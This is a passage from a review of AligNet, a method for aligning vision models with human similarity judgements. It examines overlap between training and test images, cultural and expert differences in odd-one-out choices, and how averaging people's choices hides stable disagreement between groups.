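The overlap is more serious for BREEDS, because the correct answers are the category groups themselves and most of the test photographs had probably appeared in training. Gains on ImageNet-A, which has new photographs of classes used in training, are better evidence about performance on unfamiliar images.

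One-shot tests on scenes, textures and land use differ more from the training data. Pets, where Muttenthaler and colleagues report DINOv2's largest gain, has its own photographs but shares many breeds with ImageNet, so that gain doesn't show that AligNet helps as much with categories missing from its training.

The arrangement and rating tasks are the best existing check on agreement with people, although some of their photographs could be in ImageNet. Mahner and colleagues note that common training sets do not include the THINGS photographs, but the teacher model learned from people's choices about those photographs.

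Withholding whole categories would give a clearer answer. Researchers could remove every reptile from AligNet's photographs, retrain a student, and test whether it still moves lizards closer to other animals. For BREEDS, they could remove every kind of thing that appears only in the test. This should be feasible, since about 13,000 photographs were enough for most of AligNet's benefit in one-shot learning. A new version of Levels with objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes would show whether the improved agreement with people extends to such objects.

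### Whose judgements count as human?

The people whose judgements make up Levels are a narrow sample, like the American workers who judged the THINGS images. Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited English speakers aged 18 to 50 online, and they acknowledge that people's representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures.

People from different cultures notice different things in pictures. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) summarises an experiment by Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in which Japanese participants described the context and the relationships between things in animated underwater scenes more than American participants did. Research from 2006 suggests that people's surroundings may contribute. Photographs taken in Japan contained more objects, and Americans paid more attention to context after seeing them.

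People also depict concepts differently. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) compared how people in different countries draw the same concepts. Similarity between countries' drawings matched their cultural similarity more closely than a comparison based on words did. But drawing a house is a different task from judging whether it is more like a tent or a barn, so the study doesn't show how much odd-one-out choices would vary.

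Such differences probably affect Levels more than THINGS, whose participants had to focus on the object. The instructions for Levels were looser, so cultural habits of attention could influence participants' judgements more.

A high score may also conceal disagreement with experts. Asked which of a falcon, a hawk and a parrot is the odd one out, most people would probably pick the parrot. An ornithologist might pick the hawk, because falcons are more closely related to parrots than to hawks. A model that has learned the majority's answer would be wrong by the expert's standard, which a birdwatching app might need.

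The main defence of the existing data is that AligNet mostly teaches broad distinctions, such as animals versus tools, which are probably much the same everywhere. Even monkeys can learn to separate animate from inanimate things. The way people relate foods, sports equipment and royal objects is more likely to vary, because it depends on how their society uses them.

Few studies have directly compared odd-one-out choices between cultures, or between experts and novices. Researchers could give the same triplets to comparable groups in several countries and measure how often two people agree within and between groups. If agreement is 62% within a group and 61% between groups, culture makes little difference to these judgements. If it falls to 50% between groups, one model can't represent them all equally well. Nationality alone would be a crude way to define the groups. *Diffusion Models Through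 a Global Lens* (2025) points out that people in the same country may interpret cultural objects differently because of their region, ethnicity or personal experience.

Averaging can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose 60% of people always compare tools by shape and 40% always compare them by use. Given a kitchen knife, a sword and a saucepan, those who compare by shape pair the knife with the sword, and those who compare by use pair it with the saucepan. A model fitted to everyone's choices would give these pairs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

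Those probabilities describe the population correctly but no individual in it. Given ten such triplets, each real person would use a single basis throughout. A simulated person, whose ten answers were drawn separately from the model's probabilities, would do so less than 1% of the time.

The model's score would not reveal the split either. If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would always agree with the first group and never with the second. It would still match the majority answer of five randomly chosen people about 68% of the time, because most of the five would usually come from the first group.

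Real people are unlikely to divide this neatly, but the repeated triplets in THINGS suggest that some of their disagreement is stable.

A shared representation could still be useful if people differ mainly in how much weight they give to each dimension. Researchers could test this by asking each person to judge several hundred triplets over several days. They would then fit weights to half of that person's choices and use them to predict the rest. If people's own weights predict their choices better than the average weights, the average hides real differences between them. A model could then keep the shared dimensions and learn a short list of weights for each user.
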